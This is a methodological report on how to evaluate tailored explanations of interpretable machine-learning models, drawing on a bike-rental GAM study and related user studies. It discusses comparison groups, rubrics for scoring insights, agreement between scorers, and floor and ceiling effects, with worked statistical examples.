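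In the second phase, the 122 participants read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. The researchers ordered the sentences in each recommendation by a different method and varied which method went with which event. One method used the participant's own profile, one used another participant's, and one used the average profile of the other 121 people. The fourth gave a language model (Mistral-7B) the participant's own profile, the sentences and their context. After reading, and without being able to look at the text again, participants said whether they would accept the recommendation, then answered one question about a fact and one that required them to combine information.

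| Source of the order | Correct answers | Factual questions | Combining information | Felt they understood | Would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profile | 86.5% | 89.3% | 83.6% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Another user's profile | 66.0% | 72.1% | 59.8% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Population profile | 63.9% | 68.9% | 59.0% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Language model with own profile | 73.0% | 81.1% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

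People answered significantly more questions correctly with their own order than with each alternative (p < 0.001 in all three comparisons, corrected for multiple tests). The most informative comparison is with another user's profile, where people's own order had an advantage of 20.5 percentage points. Each profile was also used for one other person who spoke the same language, so the same orders appeared equally often in both conditions. The advantage therefore can't come from orders that are better in general.

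Acceptance of the recommendations did not detectably change (p = 0.795). This makes it unlikely that people agreed with everything just because they liked their own order, and it fits the idea that they understood more without being more persuaded.

#### How far the result goes

The effect is surprisingly large for a change in order alone, so it needs replication. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with a person's own profile than with another user's, which corresponds to about 0.74 standard deviations. The texts had only six short sentences, and people typically looked at them for about 40 seconds in every condition.

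The population profile is also a weaker control than it seems. It gives nearly everyone the same order, based on what people mention most often, and nobody checked whether that order is easy to understand. Six sentences have 720 possible orders, and a good editor might find one that beats the population order by a wide margin. The experiment shows that matching the order to the user matters, but not that tailoring beats the best single order. It also has no condition in which people state what matters to them, which would be a much easier way to choose an order.

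Munduku and Negre recruited participants from lecture halls, social media and a group of doctoral students, so the results may not hold for the general public. They used everyone who completed the first phase, without calculating the necessary sample size in advance. This is more of a problem for the null result on acceptance than for the large difference in correct answers. They measured correct answers with only eight questions, two per event, and the confidence intervals do not account for how the results might change with different questions. Participants also answered from memory, and a familiar order may make sentences easier to remember without making them easier to understand.

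For the concert, 78.3% of answers were correct with the language model's order (47 of 60), compared with 73.4% with the person's own order (47 of 64). Chance could easily produce this difference. It may still be worth following up, because the language model could adapt the order to the event, whereas the fixed rule gave each person the same order every time.

The sentences described an event and did not explain how a machine-learning model works, which limits what we can infer from the study about the bike-rental result. The two experiments also differ in the signal they used (people's writing instead of their ratings), the control and the type of question, so we can't tell which of these differences produced the positive result.

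### Recommended comparison groups

A test of tailored explanations needs at least the first three groups in this table. The fourth can be smaller.

| Group | What its members receive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored | The form that the system chose for them | This is the system under test. |
| Swapped | The form that the system chose for another participant with similar expertise | Any difference from the tailored group comes from the match. |
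| Best single form | The form with the highest scores in a pilot study with other people | The comparison shows whether tailoring is worth its cost. |
| Empty explanation | Text of similar length with no useful information | If even this group scores as well as the others, the test probably can't detect differences between explanations. |

The pilot study should use the same outcome as the main experiment. If the goal is better insights, choosing the single form by its ratings would put that form at a disadvantage in the comparison. A group with no explanation is useful only if nobody has yet shown that explanations help with the task. The swapped group makes a separate random control unnecessary. When the system tailors by a trait, as the tutoring system did, every group needs to include people from both ends of that trait's range.

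All groups should go through the same preparation. If the system learns from ratings, people in every group have to rate the same number of models before they receive their final one, because they learn about the data as they rate.

If the tailored group beats the swapped group but only equals the group given the best single form, the system has found real differences between users, but the designer can give everyone the single form. If the tailored and swapped groups do equally well and both beat the single-form group, the system has probably found better designs that would suit most people and that the pilot study missed.

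Detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations would take about 750 people across the first three groups. Showing each person every condition, as Munduku and Negre did, requires fewer people. This worked for them because each condition used a different event, so participants could not reuse what they had just read. An experiment on GAMs would likewise need a different dataset for each condition.

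## Scoring the quality of an insight

Even with the right comparison groups, an experiment can detect a benefit of tailoring only if people who understand the model better also score higher. That is easy to arrange when a question has one right answer, but a freely written insight has no answer key, so the researchers have to decide what makes one insight better than another.

### The bike-rental rubric

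Rosenberger and colleagues scored each insight from 0 to 2 on specificity, on context integration (its connection to the business) and on complexity (how many variables it combines).

The table applies the rubric to two insights from the study. The scores are illustrative and are not the researchers' own.

| Insight | Specificity | Context integration | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals peak at 8–9 a.m. and 5–6 p.m., which suggests "a strong commuter pattern" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
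| Rentals are "busiest on Friday and Saturday" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first insight gives exact hours and a reason for the peaks, but it includes no recommendation for the company and uses only the time of day. The second names the days but not how much busier they are. Another scorer could reasonably give the commuter insight 2 for context, or 1 for complexity because commuting implies workdays. Its total could then range from 3 to 5, which is wide when both groups averaged a little under 2.

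Every participant had to write five insights, which also affects the averages. Someone with two excellent ideas worth 5 points each might fill the list with three trivial ones worth 1 point each and average 2.6, which someone with five middling ideas could also get. Comparing people's best two insights as well would distinguish these cases.

### Qualities missing from the rubric

The rubric has no points for correctness, so an insight can earn full marks even if no model in the study showed anything like it. Here is an invented example: "On windy Sundays above 25 degrees, rentals double between six and seven in the morning, so CityRide should staff its riverside depot early." It would earn all six points because it is specific, leads to a business decision and combines several variables.

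An insight can be wrong about the model because the user misread a chart. The weekday curve of a GAM shows how much each day adds to the prediction on top of the other terms. Saturday could have the highest point on that curve and still have fewer predicted rentals than Wednesday, because the workday curve and the pairwise interaction terms also affect the prediction. A user who reads the curve as total rentals would then write that Saturday has more predicted rentals than Wednesday, which is clear and specific but false.

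An insight can also describe the model correctly but be wrong about the world. For example, a temperature curve forced to rise all the way can lead a user to expect more rentals in a heatwave. Detailed curves can mislead users too, because some of their small bumps come from chance. In a small user study, *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) found that people tend to treat even slight visual differences as insights and to base their next steps on them. A bike-rental curve with 256 steps has many more such bumps than one with eight, so users of detailed models might score higher on specificity by describing noise.

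The rubric also gives full credit for what a participant already knew, such as when commuters travel. To find out what people learned from the model, a researcher could ask them to write down what they expect before they see any model, then give credit only for insights that add to or correct this list.

Finally, an insight can be connected to the business without helping it. "Commuters are important to CityRide" mentions the company but would change no decision. A bike-share manager could judge whether each insight was worth acting on, without knowing which group it came from.

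### Agreement between scorers

Rosenberger and colleagues call their analysis of the insights an initial step and recommend that future work also measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how consistently different people apply a rubric. Suppose two scorers rate the same 100 insights for context integration. The table shows how many insights received each pair of scores.

| | Second scorer: 0 | Second scorer: 1 | Second scorer: 2 |
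|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer: 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| First scorer: 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| First scorer: 2 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 40 + 15 + 15 = 70 insights, but some of this agreement is luck. Each scorer gives a 0 to 50% of the insights, a 1 to 30% and a 2 to 20%. If they assigned scores at random in these proportions, they would still agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

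kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 0.52

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its correction for chance matters most when one score is much more common than the others. If both scorers gave a 0 to 90% of the insights and a 1 to the rest, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Complexity scores could easily be this lopsided, since most participants only described the plots.

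#### How inconsistent scoring hides a difference

Random scoring errors widen the spread of scores without changing the average difference between the groups, so the standardised effect shrinks:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between insights. If the scorers make independent errors of similar size, reliability equals the correlation between their scores, which is 0.75 in the example. The next table shows what happens to a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations when each person writes one insight.

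| Scoring | Reliability | Observed effect | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.00 | 0.50 | 64 |
| Average of the two scorers | 0.86 | 0.46 | 74 |
| One of the two scorers | 0.75 | 0.43 | 85 |
| One much less consistent scorer | 0.50 | 0.35 | 127 |

Averaging five insights per person reduces this noise but doesn't correct for a scorer's general strictness. If a strict scorer rates more of the tailored group's insights, that group will look worse than it is, so each scorer should rate insights from both groups without knowing which group each came from.

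Adding up the dimension scores can also hide a difference. Suppose tailoring raises complexity by 0.3 standard deviations and leaves specificity and context unchanged. If the three scores vary equally and independently, the effect on the total is 0.3 ÷ √3, or about 0.17 standard deviations.

Good agreement does not make a rubric valid. Two scorers could agree perfectly that the insight about windy Sundays deserves six points.

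### Rating free insights on more than their form

Data visualisation researchers have evaluated free insights for two decades, and their methods cover much of what the bike-rental rubric leaves out. Saraiya, North and Duca (2005), in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, compared five programs for displaying gene activity. They argued that tests with set tasks represent real analysis poorly, because the tasks must be simple searches to be scored definitively.

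Their 30 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree in a biological field, explored real data and thought aloud. The researchers counted every distinct observation about the data as an insight and recorded how long each one took to reach. A biologist rated each insight's value from 1 to 5. A remark that one gene was highly active in one experiment earned 1 or 2 points, an insight about a particular biological process earned 3, and one that confirmed, refuted or created a hypothesis earned 4 or 5. The biologist and a visualisation expert together judged whether each insight was correct. Participants had listed their questions at the start, so the researchers could also separate answers to those questions from unexpected discoveries.

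This scheme would catch a false insight about windy Sundays and give little credit for a trivial one about Fridays. It also takes a lot of work, and it depends on what people choose to mention, so a talkative participant can seem more insightful than a quiet one. *The Validity, Generalizability and Feasibility of Summative Evaluation Methods in Visual Analytics* (2019) rates insight-based evaluation as easy to carry out, since it needs no set tasks or known answers, but warns that participants may misreport their insights and researchers may misunderstand them.

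Researchers do not agree on what they are counting. Battle and Ottley (2023), in *What Exactly is an Insight?*, reviewed 41 papers and found four definitions, each of which suggests a different score:

- If an insight is any observation that a user utters, researchers can simply count them.
- If it is a fact about the data, such as a correlation, they can check it against the dataset.
- If it is a hypothesis, they can assess the evidence for it and whether it is worth testing.
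- If it links a finding to what the user already knows, they need to judge the link as well as the finding.

Battle and Ottley consider the last definition the most comprehensive, though researchers still lack a formal way to represent such links. Users earn credit for these links on the context dimension of the bike-rental rubric, but unless scorers also check the underlying fact, a user can get credit for linking a false finding to the business.

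Researchers can check whether an insight is factually correct. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) describes a 2018 experiment in which 28 analysts explored samples from a population. The researchers knew the population's true patterns, so they could test each observation statistically. With a GAM, software can check whether rentals peak at eight in a given participant's model, and the rental records show whether they do in reality.

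More recent work still uses several ratings rather than one total. *Understanding Expert Exploration in EHR Visualization Tools* (2025), a plan for evaluating software that displays patients' health records, includes separate codes for correctness, unexpectedness, value to the field and whether an insight leads to action. A tailoring experiment could use the same codes, which would show if tailored explanations made insights more accurate but no more original.

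### Questions with known answers

A comprehension test avoids most disputes between scorers. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) used one to compare two ways of showing how features interact in a bike-rental model. A standard GAM with pair terms shows the effect of the hour as a curve plus several colour grids. The paper's new type of model shows it as separate curves for different conditions, such as workdays and days off.

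Twenty-five people answered two multiple-choice questions about the hour's effect with both displays. They chose the right answer 54% of the time with the separate curves and 34% of the time with the grids (p < 0.05). Most of the gap came from the question about how long it takes for the prediction to fall by 50 rentals, which ten people answered correctly with the curves and three with the grids. On the other question, 17 people were correct with the curves and 14 with the grids. Experience did not explain the difference, since the 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert also did much better with the curves (65% against 31%).

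The form of a display can thus affect what people understand about bike rentals, and a small experiment with suitable questions can detect the effect. But everyone used the separate curves first, after five warm-up questions with that display, and had no warm-up for the grids, so practice may account for part of the advantage. Two questions also cover very little of what a person might understand about a model.

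Scoring against known answers is harder in a tailoring experiment because participants have different models. The correct answer to "How much does the prediction fall between 8 and 10 a.m.?" varies from model to model, and with pair terms it also depends on other features, such as the type of day. The researcher would need to specify those features in the question and compute a separate answer key for each of the 92 models, which software can do easily. Questions about wind speed are harder to handle because some models don't include it.

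When people do badly, it helps to know which step they failed at. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Literacy*, gave 47 students separate questions on reading scatterplots, on how two methods for simplifying data work, and on analysing data with those methods. Students who knew more about a method also tended to analyse data better with it, though this does not prove that the knowledge helped, because able students may do well on everything. Separate questions would also be useful for GAMs. If a manager can read a value off each curve but does not know that the values are added together, a short lesson would probably help more than a better-fitting set of curves.

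### Predicting the model's output

Another test is to ask users what the model will predict for a new case, or how its prediction would change if one input changed. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that measured understanding in one of these ways.

Wrong answers can be as informative as right ones. The small bike-rental model from the start of this report predicts 470 rentals at eight in the morning on a Tuesday and 150 at the same hour on a Saturday. A user who answers 380 for both has added up the baseline and the two curves correctly but overlooked the pair term.

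The test measures understanding of the model, not of bicycles. A user can pass by adding up numbers without forming any idea of why Saturdays differ, and someone who perfectly predicts a flawed model's outputs will repeat its errors. Good predictions also may not lead to good decisions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) discusses a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that neither such tests nor people's own ratings predicted well how people performed together with an AI.

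### Later decisions

The most practical measure is whether people make better decisions once they no longer see the explanations. Shymanski and colleagues tested this with US Social Security pensions, where people who start claiming later receive larger monthly payments. Their 189 participants tried to choose the best claiming ages for invented people, given details such as lifespan and marital status.

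After each of ten practice cases, one group saw only the correct answer. A second group also read an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third group saw the answer with an informative explanation, for example that this person will live long, so claiming later pays off through higher monthly payments. All three groups then worked on ten new cases without explanations.

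| Group | Average error in practice, in years | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, the informative group made significantly smaller errors than the empty group (p = 0.0025), but not than the group with no explanation (p = 0.073). Measured by bonus payments, the informative group did significantly better than both (p = 0.0075 and p = 0.036). The bonus fell by a quarter of its maximum for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so a five-year error counted the same as an eight-year one. Researchers should choose the scoring rule before seeing the data, because the same result can be significant under one reasonable rule and not under another.

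Decisions also depend on arithmetic, effort and prior knowledge, all of which add noise. A null result on decisions alone would not show whether people failed to understand the explanation or understood it but could not use it. A short comprehension test would help distinguish the two.

### Feeling that one understands

Questionnaires are much easier to run than any of these tests, but they may not detect differences in understanding. In the pension study, people were equally satisfied with the agent that gave empty explanations and the one that gave informative ones. An equivalence test narrowly excluded a difference of half a point or more on the seven-point scale (p = 0.048). But the published averages imply that the informative group did about 0.6 standard deviations better on the test of understanding.

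Some rating questions seemed more informative than others. People tended to rate the informative explanations as more helpful, by about 0.3 standard deviations. This difference was not significant (p = 0.091), but with 63 people per group, the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of this size. People who made smaller errors also tended to give higher ratings for helpfulness (absolute correlation 0.32) and for the practice session (0.39), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (0.07). Asking people what they learned may therefore be somewhat more useful than asking what they enjoyed, but it is still a weak substitute for testing them.

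The earlier chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues had a similar result. People given informative explanations did better on new puzzles than people given empty explanations, but the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the agent (p = 0.85) or in how helpful they found the explanations (p = 0.21). If anything, people rated the informative explanations as less helpful. So the nearly identical usefulness ratings in the bike-rental study are poor evidence that both groups understood their models equally well.

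#### Clear explanations that people over-read

People can also understand an explanation correctly and then draw conclusions that it does not support. Xuan and colleagues tested for this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts the risk of disease. For each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one of the statements and left the other open.

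For example, a map showed how the prediction for one patient changed with glucose and body-mass index. Readers could use it to work out how the prediction would change if the patient's glucose rose to 135. The map did not show whether those two factors mattered more than the other five, but many readers assumed it did.

The table gives the share of correct answers. The 39% in the last column is a published figure, and the other three are estimates from the study's regression coefficients.

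| Explanation | Statement that it settles | Statement that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as an equation or decision tree | 50% | about 27% |

With the two explanations that people understood best, they did worse on the open statements than the 33% expected from guessing among three options. For the importance chart and the model itself, those who answered the open statements wrongly were also significantly more confident than those who answered correctly. Some participants may have avoided "impossible to infer" because they expected every question to have an answer, and each explanation had its own statements, which may have differed in difficulty. But the error resembles the one that 91% of participants made with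 SHAP charts, when they inferred what would happen if a feature increased.

Asking people to rate their understanding after a test instead of before may reduce overconfidence. In a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues, which Shymanski and colleagues also describe, people lowered their ratings after trying to answer questions about the model.

The problem especially matters for a system that learns from ratings, because it may steer people towards displays that seem clear but that they read too much into. A comprehension test for tailored models should therefore include some questions whose correct answer is "this model cannot show that". Every user could then be asked about wind speed, because that answer would be correct for those whose model leaves it out.

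## Floor and ceiling effects in user studies

Scores will not show a benefit of tailoring if nearly everyone gets the same mark, even if the rubric rewards the right qualities and scorers apply it consistently. Scores cluster at the bottom of the scale in a floor effect and at the top in a ceiling effect, so people who understand a model to different degrees get the same score.

### Why scores gather at one end

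Floor effects occur when tasks are too hard or rubrics are too demanding. Suppose an insight earns points for complexity only if it combines several variables, and most people describe one curve at a time. Someone who understands the model well and someone who barely understands it may then both score 0 for complexity. In a multiple-choice test, the floor is the average score from guessing, which is 20% with five options per question.

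Ceiling effects come from easy tasks, able participants or generous ratings. In the SHAP experiment, people correctly answered nearly nine in ten questions about the most important features with both the bar chart and the waterfall plot, so neither chart could do much better than the other. Ratings may be generous because people are polite. If most participants give an ordinary system 6 out of 7 for usefulness, they can rate a much better system only one point higher.

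A scale can be sound even when many users get the same score. *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects* (Liu and Wang, 2020) distinguishes a ceiling from a true maximum. If a model has only three curves and a user can read all three, a score of three out of three is accurate. A ceiling effect occurs only if users with the top score differ in ways a harder test would reveal.

### A worked example with a three-point score

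Suppose users' understanding follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A scorer can't see it directly and gives each user 0, 1 or 2 points, one for each of two cut-offs they pass. Suppose also that personalising the explanations raises everyone's understanding by 0.3 standard deviations.

The average score is the share of people who pass the lower cut-off plus the share who pass the higher one. With cut-offs at 1 and 2, these shares are 15.9% and 2.3% without tailoring, so the average is 0.18. With tailoring, they are 24.2% and 4.5%, so the average is 0.29. The table compares this demanding scale with others. Its power figures are for 175 people per group, which would give 80% power if researchers could measure understanding directly.

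| Cut-offs | Average without tailoring | Average with tailoring | Scores at the ends, without tailoring | Standardised effect | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct measurement) | 0.00 | 0.30 | – | 0.30 | 80% |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 31% at 0, 31% at 2 | 0.27 | 71% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 84% at 0 | 0.21 | 51% |
| −2 and −1 | 1.82 | 1.89 | 84% at 2 | 0.19 | 42% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 98% at 0 | 0.12 | 20% |

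Moving the cut-offs from the middle of the scale to 1 and 2 reduces the gain from 0.21 to 0.11 points. The standardised effect falls much less, from 0.27 to 0.21, because the scores also spread out less. If the researcher divides by the control group's standard deviation alone, it falls to 0.24. Even so, an experiment would need about 350 people per group instead of 220 to reach 80% power. With cut-offs at 2 and 3, it would need about 1,080.

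A ceiling hides slightly more of the improvement from tailoring than a floor does when the same share of people are at that end of the scale. Tailoring moves people away from a floor but pushes more of them to a ceiling, where further improvement doesn't show.

### What happens to common statistical tests

Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, simulated experiments with two groups of 50 people. When they moved both groups closer to the end of the scale without changing the underlying difference between them, tests generally became less likely to detect that difference. For one kind of whole-number score, a rank test such as Mann-Whitney detected it up to 25 percentage points more often than a t-test on transformed scores. For another kind, similar to questionnaire ratings, the two tests did about equally well.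 A version of the t-test that discards the most extreme scores did worst.

Equivalence tests can fail in a more misleading way. In several of the simulations, they increasingly supported the conclusion that the groups were equal, although the underlying difference had not changed. The worked example shows why, because the same gain of 0.3 standard deviations comes out as 0.21 points on the scale with central cut-offs but 0.11 points on the demanding one. A researcher who decides that differences under 0.2 points don't matter would count the gain as a real difference on the first scale and as negligible on the second.

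Liu and Wang ran similar simulations for a scale that cuts off scores above a maximum. With 20% of the control group at the maximum and equal spread in both groups, an ordinary t-test underestimated a true effect of 0.5 by only about 5%. Discarding everyone at the maximum raised the underestimate to about 25%.

Discarding scores can distort results even more in real data. Liu and Wang compared how many of 12 words middle-aged and older adults remembered. About 31% of the middle-aged group and 16% of the older group remembered all 12. An ordinary t-test showed a large difference of 0.89 standard deviations in favour of the middle-aged group. When the researchers removed everyone with a perfect score, the difference fell to 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.63), because they had removed many of the people who raised the middle-aged group's average.

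#### A ceiling does not automatically explain a null result

Šimkovic and Träuble describe a dispute about a 2008 experiment by Schnall, in which people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words related to cleanliness. A replication found no difference. Schnall blamed a ceiling effect, since many participants in the replication had given the harshest rating on the ten-point scale. Another researcher then simulated ratings with a similar ceiling and found that the replication still had a 70% to 84% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so the ceiling was probably not severe enough to explain the null result. The same kind of simulation is useful whenever researchers blame the scale for a null result.

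### How a ceiling creates or hides an interaction

Tailoring experiments often compare how much an explanation helps different kinds of user, and a ceiling can distort this comparison. Suppose novices have an average understanding of 0 and experts an average of 1.5, on a test with cut-offs at −0.5 and 0.5. An explanation improves both groups' understanding by 0.3. The novices' average score rises from 1.00 to 1.21, while the experts' rises only from 1.82 to 1.89. The explanation seems to help novices nearly three times as much, but even perfect scores would have raised the experts' average by only 0.18, to the maximum of 2.

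The same test can also hide a real interaction. If the explanation improves novices' understanding by 0.1 and experts' by 0.3, but both groups score only about 0.07 points higher, the researcher will conclude that the explanation helps both equally.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that this problem also arises without a ceiling effect. In an invented memory experiment, the share of correct answers falls faster over time in one condition than in the other. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew four plausible curves for this relationship. With two of them, forgetting is faster in that condition, with the third it is equally fast in both, and with the fourth it is slower.

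Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if a change of scale can make it disappear. They illustrate this with driving times. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The gain depends heavily on the starting speed when it is measured in minutes, but in km/h it is 10 in both cases.

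Sometimes several scales are reasonable. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a mentoring programme that reduces the rate at which employees quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The drop is larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote workers in relative terms (76% against 30%). A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should use percentage points. Likewise, a designer who wants users to make more correct decisions can compare gains in correct decisions directly, without claiming that one group's understanding improved more.

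#### Crossovers are safer, with some exceptions

Loftus concluded that only crossover interactions survive every change of scale that keeps scores in the same order. This helps research on tailoring, which depends on crossovers. If experts do better with form A and novices with form B, no such change will make A better for both groups.

However, crossing lines on a chart don't always justify tailoring explanations. Suppose experts score 3.4 and novices 3.0 with form A, while experts score 2.0 and novices 2.5 with form B. Changing the scale would not remove this interaction either, because experts do better than novices with A and worse with B. But both groups do better with A than with B, so everyone should get A.

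A ceiling can still hide a crossover. If experts get full marks with both forms, nobody can see that they understand more with A.

A ceiling can also create a false difference between two forms if scores spread out more with one than with the other. This could happen if one form helps some people and harms others, which is also when tailoring should work. The ceiling cuts off gains but not losses, so that form looks worse on average than it is. Liu and Wang simulated groups with equal true averages, one with 1.5 times the spread of the other. With 200 people per group and 20% of the less spread-out group at the ceiling, a t-test wrongly found a significant difference 33% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Such a large difference in spread may be rare, since a form would have to raise half the users' scores by about 1.1 standard deviations and lower the other half's by as much.

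### Was there a floor or a ceiling in the bike-rental experiment?

Both groups averaged less than 2 points out of 6 for insight, so a ceiling on these scores can't explain the null result. Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, but in that case the scores should have been close to the top of the scale.

A floor effect is more plausible, but a low average doesn't establish one. An average near 1.9 could mean that most insights earned one to three points, or that many earned nothing and a few earned a lot. Rosenberger and colleagues do not report how many insights scored 0 on each dimension of the rubric. They link to materials on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, but describe them as screens from the experiment. Readers could check there for the scores and, if they are missing, ask the researchers.

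#### A limit from the mean and standard deviation

The published figures do limit how severe a floor could have been. For any score that can't be negative:

share of scores above zero ≥ mean² ÷ (mean² + standard deviation²)

For the control group, this gives 1.88² ÷ (1.88² + 1.20²) = 0.71, so at most 29% of its insights can have a total score of 0, assuming that the published standard deviation describes individual insights. For the tailored group, the limit is 32%. Both limits are far below the 84% of zeros in the demanding version of the worked example.

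#### A limit from the rank tests

A single dimension could still have a floor, since an insight might earn its points for specificity and none for complexity. The published Mann-Whitney tests help here, because their p-values depend on how many scores are tied. For complexity, the calculation works as follows:

1. The control group wrote 275 insights and the tailored group 265. If neither group tended to score higher, the expected test statistic would be 275 × 265 ÷ 2 = 36,437.5. The published one is 36,230, about 207 lower.
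2. A p-value of 0.895 corresponds to a distance of 0.132 standard errors, so the standard error was about 207 ÷ 0.132 ≈ 1,570.
3. Without ties, it would have been about 1,813. Dividing 1,570 by 1,813 and squaring the result gives 0.75.
4. In a sample this large, 1 minus that number is approximately the sum of the cubes of the shares of insights that scored 0, 1 and 2. Here it is 0.25.

If 84% of the insights had scored 0, 14% had scored 1 and 2% had scored 2, the sum would be about 0.60. A sum of 0.25 means no single score could account for more than about 62% of the insights. The same calculation gives limits of about 58% for context integration and 49% for specificity. It assumes that the researchers' software made the usual correction for ties, which fits the published p-values. Without the correction, the p-value for complexity would have been 0.909.

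A floor effect is a poor explanation for the null result on insight quality. Even in the worst case for complexity, with 62% of insights scoring 0 and the rest split evenly between 1 and 2, a true gain of 0.3 standard deviations would still appear as about 0.25.

#### The usefulness ratings

A ceiling is more likely in the ratings of usefulness, which averaged almost 6 out of 7 in both groups. If many people gave the highest rating, they could not have rated a better model any higher. The rank test's p-value implies that at most about 24% of participants had any single usefulness score, including a perfect 7.

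However, scores can bunch just below the maximum, especially when they are averages of several questions. Someone whose ratings average 6.5 for an adequate model has little room to rate a better one much higher. A histogram would show how many people scored this close to the maximum. Without one, the nearly equal averages are weak evidence that the two groups found their models equally useful.

### Finding the problem before the main experiment

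The simplest check is to run a pilot and plot a histogram of the scores for each dimension or question. Even a small pilot can reveal a severe floor. If 25 of 30 people score 0, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of people who would score 0 runs from roughly 65% to 94%. The bike-rental experiment had a pilot of this size, and publishing the distribution of insight scores from such a pilot would show readers how much room the scale left for scores to rise or fall.

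If the pilot shows a floor effect, the researcher can give people more training, ask directly about relationships between variables, or add intermediate levels to the rubric. If it shows a ceiling effect, harder questions will help. The researcher can also keep the same measure and recruit more people, but this usually costs more.

#### Questions of graded difficulty

A test with both easy and hard questions is less likely to put everyone at one end. Falessi, Golia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literacy*, had 1,083 people answer 32 questions about charts and estimated the difficulty of each question with a Rasch model. This model places people and questions on the same scale:

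chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The difficulties ranged from −2.38 to 2.36 and averaged 0. The table shows the formula's results for a person whose ability rises from 0 to 0.5.

| Question | Chance at ability 0 | Chance at ability 0.5 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest (−2.38) | 92% | 95% | 3 |
| Average (0) | 50% | 62% | 12 |
| Hardest (2.36) | 9% | 13% | 5 |

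Questions that people answer correctly about half the time are the most sensitive to a change in ability. If a pilot shows that participants have similar abilities, most questions should be of medium difficulty for them. A wide range of difficulty is safer when participants' abilities vary a lot or are unknown.

These questions asked about the names, purposes and contents of charts, so they can't replace a test of insight into a model. A researcher could use the same method to order questions about a GAM, from reading a value off one curve to working out when a pair term reverses the effect of temperature.

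#### Positive controls

A positive control is a condition that researchers expect to change the scores. If it doesn't, the measure is probably too insensitive for a null result to be good evidence that tailoring has no effect. In a bike-rental experiment, one group could receive a short lesson that explains the commuter peaks and shows how to combine the curves with the pair terms. That group should write better insights than people who only see the model.

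To check for a ceiling effect, a study should include a control condition that could raise scores, such as a lesson, because personalisation is supposed to raise them. An empty or scrambled explanation only shows whether scores can fall, and they can fall even when participants start at the ceiling.

A study can pass this check and still be too insensitive to detect a small effect. On the scale with cut-offs at 1 and 2, a lesson that raises understanding by a full standard deviation would raise scores by about 0.8 standard deviations. An experiment with 30 people per group would detect this about 86% of the time. On the same scale, an experiment with 175 people per group would have only about a 51% chance of detecting a gain in understanding of 0.3 standard deviations. A positive control with an effect close to the one expected from tailoring is more informative, although it needs larger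 groups.

### Analysing scores that have gathered at one end

Liu and Wang recommend reporting the share of scores at each end of the scale. They reviewed articles on floor or ceiling effects and found that most of those using t-tests or comparisons of several averages treated the extreme scores as exact values. Only a minority of these articles reported how many extreme scores there were. In a tailoring experiment, researchers should report the shares separately for each group and each dimension of the rubric, because combined figures can hide a floor effect in one of them.

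The right statistical model depends on how the scores arose. An ordinal model suits a rubric with scores of 0, 1 and 2. It assumes that a hidden continuous quantity underlies the scores, as in the worked example, and estimates both the cut-offs between scores and the difference between the groups. It doesn't assume that the step from 0 to 1 represents the same improvement as the step from 1 to 2.

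Censored regression suits a more finely graded score with a hard limit, such as the number of questions answered on a fixed-length test. It treats a perfect score as a sign that the true score is at least that high. In the simulation where an ordinary t-test gave 33% false positives, censored regression gave 11%, and Liu and Wang's method, which corrects each group's mean and spread separately, gave about 3%. Both methods assume that the true scores follow a bell curve, and both did poorly when those scores were strongly skewed.

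Rohrer and Arslan advise researchers who test interactions to state which scale they assume and to show the results on any other scale they could justify. If an explanation helps novices more when measured in points but helps experts more on the hidden scale of an ordinal model, readers need to see both results.

None of these models can recover information that the scores don't contain. With 175 people per group and cut-offs at 2 and 3, only about four in the control group and eight in the tailored group would score above zero, so the comparison would depend on about a dozen people.

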